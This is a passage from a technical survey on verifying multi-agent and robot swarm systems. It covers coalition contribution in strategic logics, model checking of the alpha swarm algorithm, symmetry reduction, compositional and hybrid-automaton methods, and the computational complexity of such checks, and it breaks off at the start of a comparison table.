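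The inference has two errors. The formula that Luo and colleagues check requires only that the community eventually forms, so it would be true even if the community later broke up. Middle agent 1 also responds to user 3's queries, as it did when it handed over user 4, so the coalition takes input from outside and is not structurally independent. A designer who wants lasting communities would need a formula that contains "always" and a dependence graph that counts queries as input.

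### Overlapping coalitions

Luo and colleagues also claim that two different coalitions that share a member cannot both have full contribution to the same formula. A system of three agents is a counterexample. The example is new, but it takes only a few lines to check.

Each agent can play α or β. All three have the rule "play α", and none consults another. The group reaches its goal at the next step if agent 2 and at least one of agents 1 and 3 play α. Otherwise it enters a state from which it can never reach the goal. Since no agent takes input from another, every coalition is structurally independent, and only the guarantees need checking:

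| Coalition that follows its rules | Guarantees the goal? | How outsiders can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | no | agent 2 plays β |
| {2} | no | agents 1 and 3 both play β |
| {3} | no | agent 2 plays β |
| {1,3} | no | agent 2 plays β |
| {1,2} | yes | they cannot |
| {2,3} | yes | they cannot |
| {1,2,3} | yes | there are no outsiders |

The empty coalition also fails, because all three agents may then play β. So {1,2} and {2,3} both have full contribution to the goal, although they share agent 2.

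The mistake in the published proof is to infer from "A guarantees ψ" and "B guarantees ψ" that the agents in both A and B guarantee ψ. If {1,2} follows its rules, agent 1 plays α, and if {2,3} follows its rules, agent 3 plays α. But if only agent 2 is sure to follow its rule, agents 1 and 3 may both play β.

Only agent 2 is essential, because agent 3 can take agent 1's place. A designer who believes the false claim and stops after finding {1,2} would think agent 1 is essential too, and might spend money on making it more reliable.

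Luo and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for a coalition that guarantees ψ but consults outsiders. They add those outsiders to the coalition and take the result to be the unique minimal coalition. This can also fail. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both play α, either can reach the goal alone, and agent 1 consults agent 2. Starting from {1}, the shortcut gives {1,2}, which is not minimal because {2} guarantees the goal and consults nobody.

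Neither mistake affects the search through the dependence graph, provided it checks every closed coalition for minimality as the definition requires.

### Testing minimality without testing every subset

Luo and colleagues give a time bound of O(m²·n²·l·2ⁿ) for checking full contribution, where n is the number of agents in the coalition, m is the number of states in the system, and l is the length of the formula. The factor 2ⁿ comes from testing every subset of the coalition to check that none is both semantically and structurally independent. They still describe the problem as taking exponential time in the journal version.

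In their follow-up paper, Luo and colleagues handle changes to some agents by reusing the earlier results for subsets in which no agent has changed. But if even one member of the coalition has changed, at least half of its subsets include a changed agent, so they can reuse at most half of the results.

A bound of this kind shows that a method finishes within the stated time, but a faster method may exist. For a given coalition, the search through all subsets is unnecessary. The argument below, which is also new, rests on two facts.

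Adding agents to a coalition never destroys a guarantee, because it can only remove computations. If coalitions A and B are both structurally independent, so is their union. When all members of A and B follow their rules, the system can reach only states that are reachable both when just A's members follow theirs and when just B's members do. In those states, each member consults only agents in its own coalition, so none consults an agent outside the union.

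It follows that any set of agents contains a largest structurally independent coalition, namely the union of all those inside it. This may be the empty coalition, which counts as structurally independent because it has no members to consult anyone. To test whether A is minimal, do the following for each of its members in turn:

1. Remove the member from A, and call the remaining agents R.
2. Find all the states that the system can reach while the agents in R follow their rules and everyone else acts freely.
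3. If an agent in R consults anyone outside R in one of these states, delete it from R and return to step 2.
4. When no more deletions are necessary, check whether R guarantees ψ.

The coalition A is minimal if R fails to guarantee ψ every time.

Step 3 never deletes a member of a structurally independent coalition C inside R. Every state found in step 2 can also arise when only C follows its rules, because those rules are among the rules of R and so exclude no additional computations. In such states, members of C consult only one another, so step 3 keeps them. The procedure therefore ends with the largest structurally independent coalition that lacks the removed member.

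It is enough to test R for each member of A. Suppose some smaller coalition inside A is structurally independent and guarantees ψ. It lacks at least one member of A, so it lies inside the R for that member. Adding agents never destroys a guarantee, so that R also guarantees ψ, and step 4 detects this.

In the five-agent example, suppose all five agents guarantee the whole task, and the question is whether a smaller coalition would do. If the graph stays the same when some agents break their rules, the procedure gives these results:

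| Agent removed | Agents deleted afterwards | R at the end |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, then c | {d,e} |
| b | c | {a,d,e} |
| c | none | {a,b,d,e} |
| d | c | {a,b,e} |
| e | b and d, then c | {a} |

Testing every smaller coalition would take 31 checks, including one for the empty coalition. The procedure needs at most five. Here one check is enough because {a,b,d,e} contains all the other coalitions in the last column, so if it can't guarantee the task, neither can they.

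The difference grows quickly with the size of the coalition. A coalition of 20 agents contains 1,048,575 smaller coalitions, but the procedure tests at most 20 of them and needs at most 400 searches for reachable states to find them. The number of reachable states may be enormous, but that affects both methods.

Luo and colleagues also use the flawed "followed" labels to check structural independence. The checker can do steps 2 and 3 without these labels by deleting joint actions to find the reachable states, as in the direct check of a guarantee.

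### Finding one coalition, or all of them

A similar procedure finds a coalition with full contribution when the designer has no candidate. It starts with the set of all agents, provided that they guarantee ψ together, and tries to remove each agent once. It removes the agent if the remaining agents still guarantee ψ, and keeps it otherwise. One try per agent is enough, because a coalition that fails to guarantee ψ would still fail with fewer agents. For n agents, this takes at most n checks of ψ after the initial one.

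The result can depend on the order in which the procedure tries to remove agents. In the three-agent system, it finds {2,3} if it tries agent 1 first, and {1,2} if it tries agent 3 first.

Listing every coalition with full contribution can still take exponential time because there may be exponentially many of them. Suppose 20 agents don't consult each other, all have the rule "play α", and reach their goal if at least ten of them play α. Every group of ten then has full contribution, and there are 184,756 such groups.

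A designer can find where a system is vulnerable without the full list. To test whether an agent belongs to every coalition with full contribution, the designer removes it from the set of all agents and computes R. If R doesn't guarantee ψ, any coalition that guarantees ψ must either include that agent or depend on information from outside. This takes one check of ψ per agent. It shows that agent 2 is essential in the three-agent system and that no single agent is essential in the system of 20.

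## What has model checking found when applied to swarm rules?

The alpha algorithm is a rule meant to keep a swarm of robots together using only radio. Nembrini described it in a doctoral thesis in 2005, and researchers studied it in simulation and on real robots. In 2012, Dixon and colleagues analysed it with a model checker.

Each robot drives forward, regularly broadcasts the message "Are you there?" and counts the replies from robots in range. If the count drops below a threshold, α, the robot turns 180 degrees, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. When the count recovers, the robot turns in a random direction, because otherwise the swarm would collapse.

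### The alpha algorithm on a grid

Real robots move through continuous space, which has infinitely many positions. Dixon and colleagues replaced it with a square grid whose edges wrap around, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each cell holds at most one robot, which faces north, south, east or west and moves one cell per step. Its radio reaches the eight surrounding cells. With α set to 1, a robot counts as connected if at least one other robot is in range.

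Every robot is in one of two modes. In forward mode it travels normally, and in coherence mode it is trying to find the swarm again. Its next step depends on its mode and on whether it is connected:

| Mode | Connected? | Next step | New mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | yes | move ahead | forward |
| Forward | no | turn 180° and move | coherence |
| Coherence | no | move ahead | coherence |
| Coherence | yes | turn 90° left or right and move | forward |

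If another robot occupies the cell ahead, the robot sidesteps left or right. If both those cells are full, it moves backwards, and if that is impossible too, it stays where it is.

The property to check was that every robot always reconnects eventually, however often it loses contact. The robots start in different cells, all connected, and can face in any direction.

Dixon and colleagues tried four schedulers. Under synchrony, all robots move at once. Under strict turn-taking, they move one at a time in a fixed order. Non-strict turn-taking also gives each robot one move per round, but the order can change between rounds, so a robot may move last in one round and first in the next. Under fair asynchrony, a robot may take any finite number of steps before another one moves.

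On a 5×5 grid, a robot has 25 possible positions, four directions and two modes, so it can be in 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 global states, and three have eight million. Because of this growth, the comparison of schedulers covered only two robots on grids of up to 8×8 and three robots on 5×5 and 6×6 grids.

### One robot too many

The model checker, NuSMV, gave the same verdict on every grid size tried:

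| Scheduler | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | fails | fails |
| Non-strict turn-taking | fails | fails |
| Strict turn-taking | fails | fails |
| Synchrony | holds | fails |

When the robots moved one at a time, a check took less than two minutes for two robots and more than an hour for three. When they all moved at the same time, a check took less than a second for two robots. For three, it took less than an hour on the 5×5 grid and more than an hour on the 6×6 grid.

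The counterexample for strict turn-taking shows how waiting for a turn can separate two robots. Both face north in neighbouring columns, with robot 2 one row ahead. Robot 2 moves north, which puts it two rows ahead and out of range. Robot 1 acts next and, because robot 2 is out of range, turns around and moves south. Then robot 2 turns around and moves south too. From then on, robot 2 stays two or three rows behind robot 1, and neither turns again.

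When two robots run synchronously, they react to a lost connection in the same step, which always reunites them as long as neither has to sidestep. A robot in forward mode was connected one step earlier, so when the pair loses contact, turning around takes both robots back to cells where they were in range of each other.

This argument breaks down with a third robot, because two robots can stay in contact with each other while the third drops out. The following counterexample is on a 5×5 grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 4. Each pair of numbers gives a robot's column and row:

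| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) north | (0,1) north | (1,0) south |
| 1 | (0,1) north | (0,2) north | (1,4) south, contact lost |
| 2 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north |
| 3 | (0,3) north | (0,4) north | (1,1) north |
| 7 | (0,2) north | (0,3) north | (1,0) north |

Robot 3 leaves across the bottom edge, detects that it is alone and turns back. By the time it returns to its starting cell, the other two have moved on. All three then travel north at the same speed, so robot 3 never catches up. Step 7 repeats step 2, and the loop can continue forever. Robots 1 and 2 don't turn back for robot 3 because each still has one neighbour, which is all that α = 1 requires.

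The first of two changes that seemed likely to help was to extend the radio range from one cell to two. Under synchrony, the property still held for two robots, now on grids of up to 10×10, and still failed for three on grids from 6×6 to 8×8. In the counterexample for the 6×6 grid, two robots again travel together while the third follows out of range.

The second change was to raise α to 2, so that a robot turns back unless it can detect both of the others. The property failed again for three robots on all grids from 5×5 to 8×8. All three robots end up in coherence mode, travelling in the same direction and each looking for the swarm. Raising α also makes the property stricter, because a robot now needs two neighbours to count as connected. In the published counterexample, all three robots therefore count as disconnected, even though two of them stay next to each other. The property also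 failed on an 8×8 grid when the longer range was combined with the higher α.

### A flaw in the rule or in the model?

A failure on a small wrap-around grid might not occur in open space. Wrapping can also hide failures. In a 4×4 version of the example above, robot 3's first move across the bottom edge would take it to (1,3), diagonally next to robot 2 in (0,2), and it would never lose contact with both of the others. Dixon and colleagues used only grids of at least 5×5 for this reason.

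They also checked whether the grid's wrapping could have caused the failures. They call a counterexample "grid independent" if the robots could make the same moves on an infinite grid and be connected at exactly the same times. They proved that, under synchrony, a grid-independent counterexample on one grid can be extended to every larger grid, so one such counterexample on a 5×5 grid shows that the rules also fail on all larger grids with the same number of robots and the same settings. The theorem does not apply to successes, since two robots moving apart forever in open space might meet again on a grid that wraps.

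The scheduler was harder to choose. Dixon and colleagues concluded that synchrony was the best of the four models and that the failures under the other three would not occur in practice. They had expected fair asynchrony to be the most realistic, because real robots have no common clock and their motors differ slightly, but it lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another stands still. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per movement step, so two robots that lose contact react at nearly the same moment.

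This is a good reason to set aside the failures under turn-taking, but it gives weaker support to the success under synchrony. "Nearly the same moment" allows for small delays, which none of the four schedulers represents.

The success also depends on how the model treats collisions. The synchronous model lets a robot enter a cell in the same step as another robot leaves it, as robot 1 does throughout the example above. A real robot might sidestep instead. For example, robot 1 might face north with robot 2 in the cell directly ahead, facing east. If robot 1 sidesteps to the west while robot 2 moves east, they end up two columns apart and out of range. Both turn back, so robot 1 now heads south and robot 2 heads west. This leaves them one column and two rows apart, still out of range, and in open space they then move further apart forever. Wrapping reunites them on a 5×5 grid, but not on grids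 of 6×6, 7×7 or 8×8. This example is not in the paper, but it follows from the rule in the table and the instruction to sidestep when the cell ahead is occupied.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019) left synchrony out of their experiments in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* for a related reason. Synchrony allows two robots facing each other in adjacent cells to swap places, which real robots cannot do. Such a swap occurs in the first step of the counterexample that Dixon and colleagues give for the longer radio range. The three-robot example above contains no swap, so this objection does not affect it.

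Dixon and colleagues also compared their synchronous counterexamples with simulations. They wrote a separate program in NetLogo, an environment for simulating groups of agents, and gave it the number of robots, the value of α and the starting positions from each counterexample. Each time, they saw a run of the same form as the counterexample. The simulated space wrapped around, as it did in the model, but was not limited to a small grid. The agreement makes a mistake in the NuSMV code unlikely. It is weaker evidence about physical robots, because both programs simplify movement in similar ways.

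Nembrini had already described this flaw, which is the best evidence that it is real. If a single link joins two parts of a swarm and that link breaks, the robots on each side may still have enough neighbours, so none of them turns back. Nembrini later designed the Beta algorithm to solve this problem. The model checker found the same flaw with only three robots.

### Removing duplicate situations

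Many global states of a swarm on a grid differ only in ways that don't matter. If all the robots shift two cells east, or the whole arrangement rotates by 90 degrees, the robots are in the same positions relative to one another. A technique called symmetry reduction treats such states as one.

Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by describing the swarm from one robot's point of view. This reference robot always stays in cell (0,0) and faces north. When it moves forward, the model instead moves all the others south, and when it turns, the model rotates the others around it. The reference robot therefore needs no variables for position or direction. On an 8×8 grid, removing them divides the number of states by 64 × 4 = 256, but the new model needed an additional two-valued variable, so the actual factor was about half that. For three robots under fair asynchrony, the number of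 possible states fell from 134.2 million to 1.1 million.

The method increased the largest grid that could be checked with three robots from 8×8 to 16×16. On a 6×6 grid, it cut the time for one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. Applying it to the model of Dixon and colleagues changed no verdicts, as expected if it removes only duplicates.

The method helps much less as robots are added, because it removes the position and direction of only one robot, regardless of the total. A full check of four robots on a 6×6 grid did not finish within the five-day limit. Antuña and colleagues still found a counterexample for four robots by restricting the starting positions. The counterexample refutes the property despite the restriction, but if the restricted check had found no failure, the other starting positions would have remained untested.

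Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with an explicit procedure for avoiding collisions and a record of how many neighbours each robot had previously. The property held for two robots taking strict turns on a 5×5 grid, whereas Dixon and colleagues had found that it failed in the same setting. Antuña and colleagues believe their model is closer to the intended algorithm, but they write that further investigation is needed to determine whether either model is incorrect.

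Both teams modelled the rule from the same short description and had to fill in details that it leaves open. Neither result for two robots taking turns can be treated as a fact about the alpha algorithm until someone compares both models with the robots' actual program.

In the new model, the property also held for three robots on grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4. The 2×2 and 3×3 results are trivial if the radio reaches one cell and the grid wraps, because every cell is then next to every other and no robot can lose contact. On the 5×5 grid, the property failed for three robots in this model too.

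### Agents that coordinate through shared variables

Symmetry reduction shrinks the model of the whole swarm. Another approach shrinks each agent's model before combining the models. Di Stefano and Lang's *Compositional Verification of Stigmergic Collective Systems* applied this approach to agents that coordinate by stigmergy, leaving information in a shared medium as ants do with scent trails.

In these systems, the medium is a set of shared variables, but each agent has its own copy. When an agent assigns a new value, it later sends the value and a timestamp to its neighbours, which adopt the value if it is newer than theirs and pass it on. After an agent reads a variable, it also checks whether its neighbours have a newer value. Messages can travel at any time between the agents' steps, so even a few agents can produce a huge number of different computations.

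One example is leader election. Seven nodes are numbered 0 to 6, and each has a variable called "leader" that starts at 7. The local rule is "if leader is greater than your own number, replace it with your own number". The nodes should eventually all agree on node 0 as leader.

It isn't obvious that the nodes will agree on node 0, because newer values replace older ones even when the newer value is worse. Node 3 may write a 3 before it receives the 0 that node 0 has already written. The 3 then has the later timestamp and can replace the 0 throughout the group. When the 3 reaches node 0, node 0 writes 0 again. Di Stefano and Lang proved by model checking that, assuming fairness, groups of five, six and seven nodes always reach agreement on node 0.

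Their procedure has four steps:

1. Translate each agent into a separate process. At any point, the process can take its own step, let another agent take one, send a waiting message or react to a message.
2. Work out which values the messages can contain. Considered alone, an agent would have to be ready for any value that a variable can hold, which would make its process enormous. The program therefore applies all the assignments in the rules again and again, in any order, until no new values appear. In the election with seven nodes, this leaves only the values 0 to 7.
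3. Generate the states of each process separately, hide the actions that are irrelevant to the property, and merge states that behave in the same way.
4. Combine the reduced processes, reduce the result again and check the property.

The second step may include values that never occur, but this cannot cause a false alarm. If no agent ever sends a value, the transitions for receiving it disappear when the processes are combined.

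Di Stefano and Lang compared this method with a standard one, which generates the states of the whole system first and reduces them afterwards:

| System | Standard method | Compositional method |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, 3 agents, any order | 4,787 s, 30,865 MiB | 4,071 s, 11,113 MiB |
| Flock, 3 agents, round-robin | 1,875 s, 12,000 MiB | 4,461 s, 11,805 MiB |
| Formation, 3 agents, round-robin | 1,670 s, 1,657 MiB | 2,511 s, 1,938 MiB |
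| Leader election, 5 nodes | 10 s, 41 MiB | 34 s, 117 MiB |
| Leader election, 6 nodes | 77 s, 147 MiB | 104 s, 225 MiB |
| Leader election, 7 nodes | 1,901 s, 2,038 MiB | 374 s, 404 MiB |
| Transaction voting, 2 workers | 9 s, 50 MiB | 67 s, 93 MiB |
| Transaction voting, 3 workers | 500 s, 209 MiB | 233 s, 322 MiB |

The flock has three agents on a 5×5 grid. Each agent may copy the direction of a nearby agent, and the property is that all three eventually move in the same direction. In the formation example, three agents on a line of length 10 should end up at least two spaces apart. In the voting example, a coordinator asks the workers to approve transactions and should complete infinitely many of them.

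The compositional method was slower in five of the eight cases. Three of these were small systems, where preparing each process separately probably took more time than it saved. The other two used round-robin scheduling. A fixed order reduces the number of computations, which helps the standard method. But the compositional method must add a scheduler process that constrains all the agents, and Di Stefano and Lang think this creates a bottleneck.

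The compositional method's advantage appears as the number of agents grows. Going from six nodes to seven made the standard method about 25 times slower and the compositional method less than four times slower. When the flock's agents could act in any order, the compositional method mainly saved memory. The standard method came close to the experiment's 32 GiB limit, while the compositional method needed about a third of that. Even so, checking three agents on 25 cells took more than an hour.

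### Robots with continuous clocks

Grids and schedulers both replace continuous quantities with discrete steps. A hybrid automaton keeps some of these quantities continuous. It has a finite number of modes, like an ordinary transition system, but it also has variables that change smoothly over time within each mode.

In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) used such automata to model robots that come to flash in unison. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets it to 0. When a robot sees a flash, it multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor, such as 1.3. If the result would be 1 or more, the robot resets its clock to 0 instead, which puts it in step with the robot that flashed.

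Suppose two robots' clocks start at 0 and 0.5, with a factor of 1.3. After half a time unit, robot 2 flashes, and robot 1, which has reached 0.5, jumps to 0.65. Robot 1 flashes 0.35 time units later, and robot 2 jumps from 0.35 to 0.455. The robots continue to take turns, and at the ninth flash both clocks reset together.

The clocks in this model determine who acts when, so there is no separate scheduler to choose. A clock can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot list all the states. Schupp and colleagues instead calculated regions that contain every state the system can reach. The regions may be slightly too large, but if the clocks are synchronised everywhere in them, the system's clocks are synchronised too.

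Their first models handled at most seven robots and covered too short a time to show that the robots synchronised. They then analysed each robot's clock separately, recorded the time so that they could match the clocks up again, and merged branches that led to the same result. With these changes, they proved in 232 seconds that 280 robots synchronise.

This number is much larger than the others in this field, but the proof covers only one starting arrangement, in which the clocks had exact values spread evenly over the cycle. Because the rule is deterministic, the system can then follow essentially one course, and the proof amounts to a very careful simulation of it. When Schupp and colleagues allowed each clock to start anywhere in a small range, between 1/100 and 3/100 of a cycle wide, they could prove synchronisation for two robots. With three, the analysis produced thousands of branches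 and reached its 60-second limit without a result.

Synchronisation cannot be proved for all starting values, because even two robots sometimes never synchronise. If the factor is 1.3 and the clocks start at 0 and 13/23, the second robot flashes after 10/23 of a time unit, and the first robot's clock jumps from 10/23 to 13/23. The clocks have now swapped values, and they swap again at every later flash. An ordinary simulation would probably miss this case, because even a tiny deviation from 13/23 grows with each flash until the robots synchronise.

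### Larger groups and narrower questions

Apart from the flashing robots with exact starting values, none of these checks covered more than seven agents. Some published experiments involve larger groups but address more limited questions.

*Formal Verification of Emergent Properties* (Boumaza, Tolba and Ober, 2021) uses UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to model ducks that try to swim together on a lake without colliding. With 20 ducks, UPPAAL took 49 seconds to check that no two ducks ever collide and 114 seconds to check that the system never gets stuck. With 40 ducks, neither check could be completed because there were too many states to explore (state explosion). But the check for flocking took less than a tenth of a second even with 100 ducks.

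The difference arises because the safety checks cover all computations, whereas the flocking check looks for at least one in which all the ducks are close together at some moment. The program can stop as soon as it finds one. The result shows that the ducks can form a flock, but they might fail to do so in every other computation. The model also contains a central process that calculates the distances and signals to each duck whether it is close to the flock, so the ducks don't rely on their own senses alone.

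Bounded model checking narrows the question in another way, by considering all computations up to a fixed number of steps. It expresses whether the property can fail within those steps as one large logical formula and passes that formula to a program that searches for a solution.

*Intuitive Modelling and Formal Analysis of Collective Behaviour in Foraging Ants*, by De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues, applies this method to ten ants on a grid. The ants wander until they find food or smell a scent trail. They always know the direct way back to the nest, and they lay scent as they return. In 200 simulations of 800 steps each, or 80 steps per ant, the ants gathered along the shortest path between nest and food. Their average distance from it fell below two cells after 21 steps per ant and was 0.6 cells at the end.

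The bounded check covered every computation of the same length in which the ants act in a fixed order. It tested whether all ants are within two cells of the path after 800 steps. The check found a counterexample in which the ants gather around the path as expected, but one then wanders off and ends up three cells away. This can happen because an ant doesn't always detect the scent, even when close to the trail.

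The counterexample refutes the claim that every ant is certain to be near the path at that moment. The failure is mild, though, because the other ants stay close and the stray one may return a few steps later. A designer who only needs most ants to use the path most of the time would have to check a different property.

De Nicola and colleagues also checked the claim that the ten ants can never all gather along the path if only one of them has found the food at the start. The check produced a counterexample in which they do all gather, so one successful ant can be enough.

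The same problem of unlikely failures appears in *Modelling Flocks of Birds and Colonies of Ants from the Bottom Up*, by De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues. In their model, ants choose between a short and a long route to food and prefer the one with more scent. An exhaustive check showed that the ants don't always settle on the short route. If all of them happen to take the long route first, only that route carries scent, and they may keep using it. If ten ants each chose their first route by tossing a coin, all ten would take the long route about once in 1,024 trials. De Nicola and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic because real ants spread over both routes at first, so they turned to simulation. With 15 ants and a medium sensitivity to differences in scent, all the ants had abandoned the long route in 11% of runs after ten rounds and in 84% after 25.

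A flock of 29 birds attacked by a predator was studied by simulation from the start, with 1,000 runs for each level of cohesion tested. The grid had 1024×1024 cells, so each bird had about a million possible positions, compared with 25 for a robot in the smallest model of the alpha algorithm.

In *Rigorous Analysis of Idealised Pathfinding Ants in Higher-Order Logic*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2024) proved that the ant colony in their idealised model finds the shortest path. They did this without listing states, using HOL Light, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). Such a proof can cover long-term behaviour that a bounded check cannot reach, but people have to work out the argument, whereas a model checker needs only the model and the formula.

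## How much does an exhaustive check cost?

The computation needed for an exhaustive check is roughly the work per global state multiplied by the number of global states. The total is large because there are so many states, though the work for each one is modest. For the alpha algorithm, the program computes which robots are in range of one another, applies the rule to each robot and records which states can follow.

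### Two hundred states per robot

A robot that follows the alpha algorithm on the 5×5 grid can be in 200 states, so each additional robot multiplies the number of global states by 200. The times below assume a program that handles a million states per second:

| Robots | Global states, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
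| 5 | 320 billion | 3.7 days |
| 6 | 64 trillion | 2 years |
| 10 | about 10²³ | 3.2 billion years |

The assumed speed is optimistic, since Dixon and colleagues needed more than an hour to check three robots taking turns on this grid. A computer a thousand times faster could check only about one more robot in the same time. Memory is also a limit, because storing every state at one byte per robot takes 24 megabytes for three robots and 1.6 terabytes for five.

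The numbers are upper limits because robots cannot share a cell and the rules may never lead to some of the states. For ten robots, excluding states with shared cells still leaves about an eighth of the total.

The number of states depends on more than the number of agents. Inverso and colleagues point out that a single two-way choice, such as a coin toss, can double it. Leaving the value of a 32-bit number open can multiply it by 4.3 billion. Messages that may arrive out of order increase it further.

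### Counting the orders

Inverso and colleagues' figure of about 34,000 orders for three agents comes from counting the ways the agents' actions can be interleaved. Suppose three traders each carry out four actions in a fixed sequence, so that a complete run has 12 places. The first trader's actions can take any four of these, which gives 495 possibilities. The second trader's can take any four of the remaining eight, which gives 70, and the third trader's fill the rest. The total is 495 × 70 = 34,650 orders.

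For four traders with five actions each, the same calculation gives 15,504 × 3,003 × 252, or about 11.7 billion orders. Adding one trader and one action per trader multiplied the number of orders by more than 300,000.

Many of these orders pass through the same global states, so a model checker doesn't need to try each order separately. Suppose the global state depends only on how many actions each trader has completed. Three traders who have each completed between zero and four actions can be in 5³ = 125 global states. In the larger example, 6⁴ = 1,296 states cover all 11.7 billion orders.

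This saving shrinks if the state depends on who acted first. Many exchanges fill the earlier of two equally good orders first, so a model of one has to record which order arrived first. Runs that would otherwise have reached the same state then reach different ones.

### What "polynomial time" refers to

Research papers often describe model checking as fast, which is true by the measure they use. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems using temporal logic specifications* gives an algorithm for computation tree logic (CTL), in which every temporal operator is paired with "on all computations" or "on some computation". The algorithm's running time is proportional to the length of the formula and to the size of the state graph, which contains all the global states and the transitions between them.

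To find the states from which some computation reaches p, the program marks every state where p is true and then follows the arrows backwards, marking each state it finds. It follows each arrow at most once. For a longer formula, the program makes one such pass for each operator, starting with the innermost.

Checking a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) takes more computation. The program builds an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the computations that violate the formula. It then runs the automaton alongside the system and searches for a loop that the automaton accepts. The automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely matters because designers' formulas tend to be short. For "robot 1 is always eventually in contact", a two-state automaton is enough.

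Both algorithms take the state graph as input, but designers write a rule for each agent and a description of the environment. Adding a robot lengthens what they write by a few lines and makes the graph 200 times larger, so an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the graph is exponential in the length of the designer's description. The O(m²·n·l) bound for ATL-Γ is also exponential in that length, since m is the number of global states. For ten agents, the factor of 2ⁿ in the published bound for full contribution is 1,024, which is small compared with 10²³ states.

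Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, examine how hard the check is when the input is a list of communicating programs, one per agent. Checking a CTL formula is then PSPACE-complete, even if the formula can also describe what agents know. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It is PSPACE-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including all NP-complete problems.

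The check needs so little memory because a program can look for a reachable bad state by guessing a path one step at a time, storing only the current state and a count of the steps. Once the count exceeds the number of global states, the path must have repeated a state, so the program can stop. For ten robots, the current state fits into 80 bits and the counter into 77. Real computers can't guess, but Savitch's theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guesses while at most squaring the memory.

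A search that does not store the states it visits would be extremely slow, because it keeps recalculating them. The standard algorithms avoid this by storing visited states, but then need exponential memory on compact inputs, as *Complexity Results for Model Checking* points out.

### Simple rules that are hard to predict

Verification is also PSPACE-complete when every agent follows a deterministic rule and the order of action is fixed, even though only one computation then starts from each state and the checker just has to follow it. The difficulty therefore does not come only from schedulers and free choices.

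Barrett, Marathe and colleagues (2006), in *Complexity of reachability problems for finite discrete dynamical systems*, studied networks in which each agent holds one bit and the agents update in a fixed order. Each agent's rule depends only on how many of the bits held by itself and its neighbours are 1. Deciding whether such a system ever reaches a given global state from a given start is PSPACE-complete, even if all agents have the same rule and the same number of neighbours. An earlier version, *Analysis Problems for Sequential Dynamical Systems and Communicating State Machines* (Barrett, Hunt and colleagues, 2001), outlines the proof.

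The proof shows that such agents can imitate a computer with limited memory. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, writes a new one and moves left or right, as a finite table prescribes. Suppose the tape has a fixed length and an agent sits on each cell. The agent's state records the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the state of the head. All agents then follow one local rule:

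- If the head is on your cell, write the new symbol and let the head go.
- If the head is on a neighbouring cell and the table moves it to yours, take it over.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

When all agents act at once, each step of the system reproduces one step of the machine. The agents reach the global state that stands for "finished, answer yes" if and only if the machine answers yes. A fast method for predicting the agents' behaviour would therefore also quickly predict the result of any program that fits on the tape.

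These agents need more than one bit and have to know which neighbour holds which value, so Barrett and colleagues replace each of them with a group of one-bit agents. They size the groups differently so that counting the ones reveals every value. Suppose an agent and its two neighbours can each have the value 0, 1 or 2, and each unit of value adds 1 one to the count for the agent, 3 for the first neighbour and 9 for the second. A count of 14 can then only be 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 9, so the values are 2, 1 and 1.

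A system of 50 one-bit agents can pass through as many as 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵, before it repeats one. Some runs of this length are still predictable. For example, if the agents form a row that counts in binary, anyone can calculate their state at any step. But probably no shortcut like this works for every rule. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no method of prediction is likely to be more efficient than running the simulation.

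They also identified a large class of rules that are easy to check. Agents update one at a time, and each sets its bit to 1 if at least some fixed number of the bits it sees, including its own, are 1. Such a system always settles within 3m/2 rounds, where m is the number of links between agents. The proof assigns each global state a number that depends partly on how many links join agents that disagree. For n agents, this number starts at no more than 3m + n and never falls below n. It drops by at least 2 every time an agent changes its bit, so there can be at most 3m/2 changes.

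The scheduler also affects the outcome. Take four agents in a ring with the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, each adopting the majority among itself and its two neighbours. If they all update together, every bit flips at every step, but if they update in turn, starting with the first, they all hold 0 after one round.

Simultaneous updating can also make majority rules hard to predict. *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete* (Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues, 2019) models people who hold one of two opinions and switch whenever most of their influencers disagree with them. Everyone updates at once, and one person can influence another without being influenced in return. Deciding whether opinions ever settle is PSPACE-complete, even if nobody has more than six influencers.

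Chistikov and colleagues show that agents following a majority rule can form circuits that simulate a Turing machine. Because the rule treats the two opinions alike and cannot express "not", they represent each logical value with two agents who disagree, so that (1,0) means true and (0,1) means false. Swapping the two agents' roles then gives "not". For "and", an agent follows the majority of two inputs and a third agent that always holds 0, so it adopts 1 only if both inputs are 1.

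For some networks, it is easy to tell from their shape whether opinions will settle. If influence never runs in a circle, opinions settle within as many steps as the longest chain of influence. If everyone influences everyone else, opinions settle from every starting point exactly when the number of people is odd. For networks in general, there is no fast test for whether opinions settle, unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast solution.

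### The extra cost of looking for a strategy

All these results concern agents whose rules are already known. It is usually more expensive to find out whether a coalition has any strategy that works. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, compare the costs for two kinds of input:

| Question | Input lists every state and transition | Input is a compact description |
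|---|---|---|
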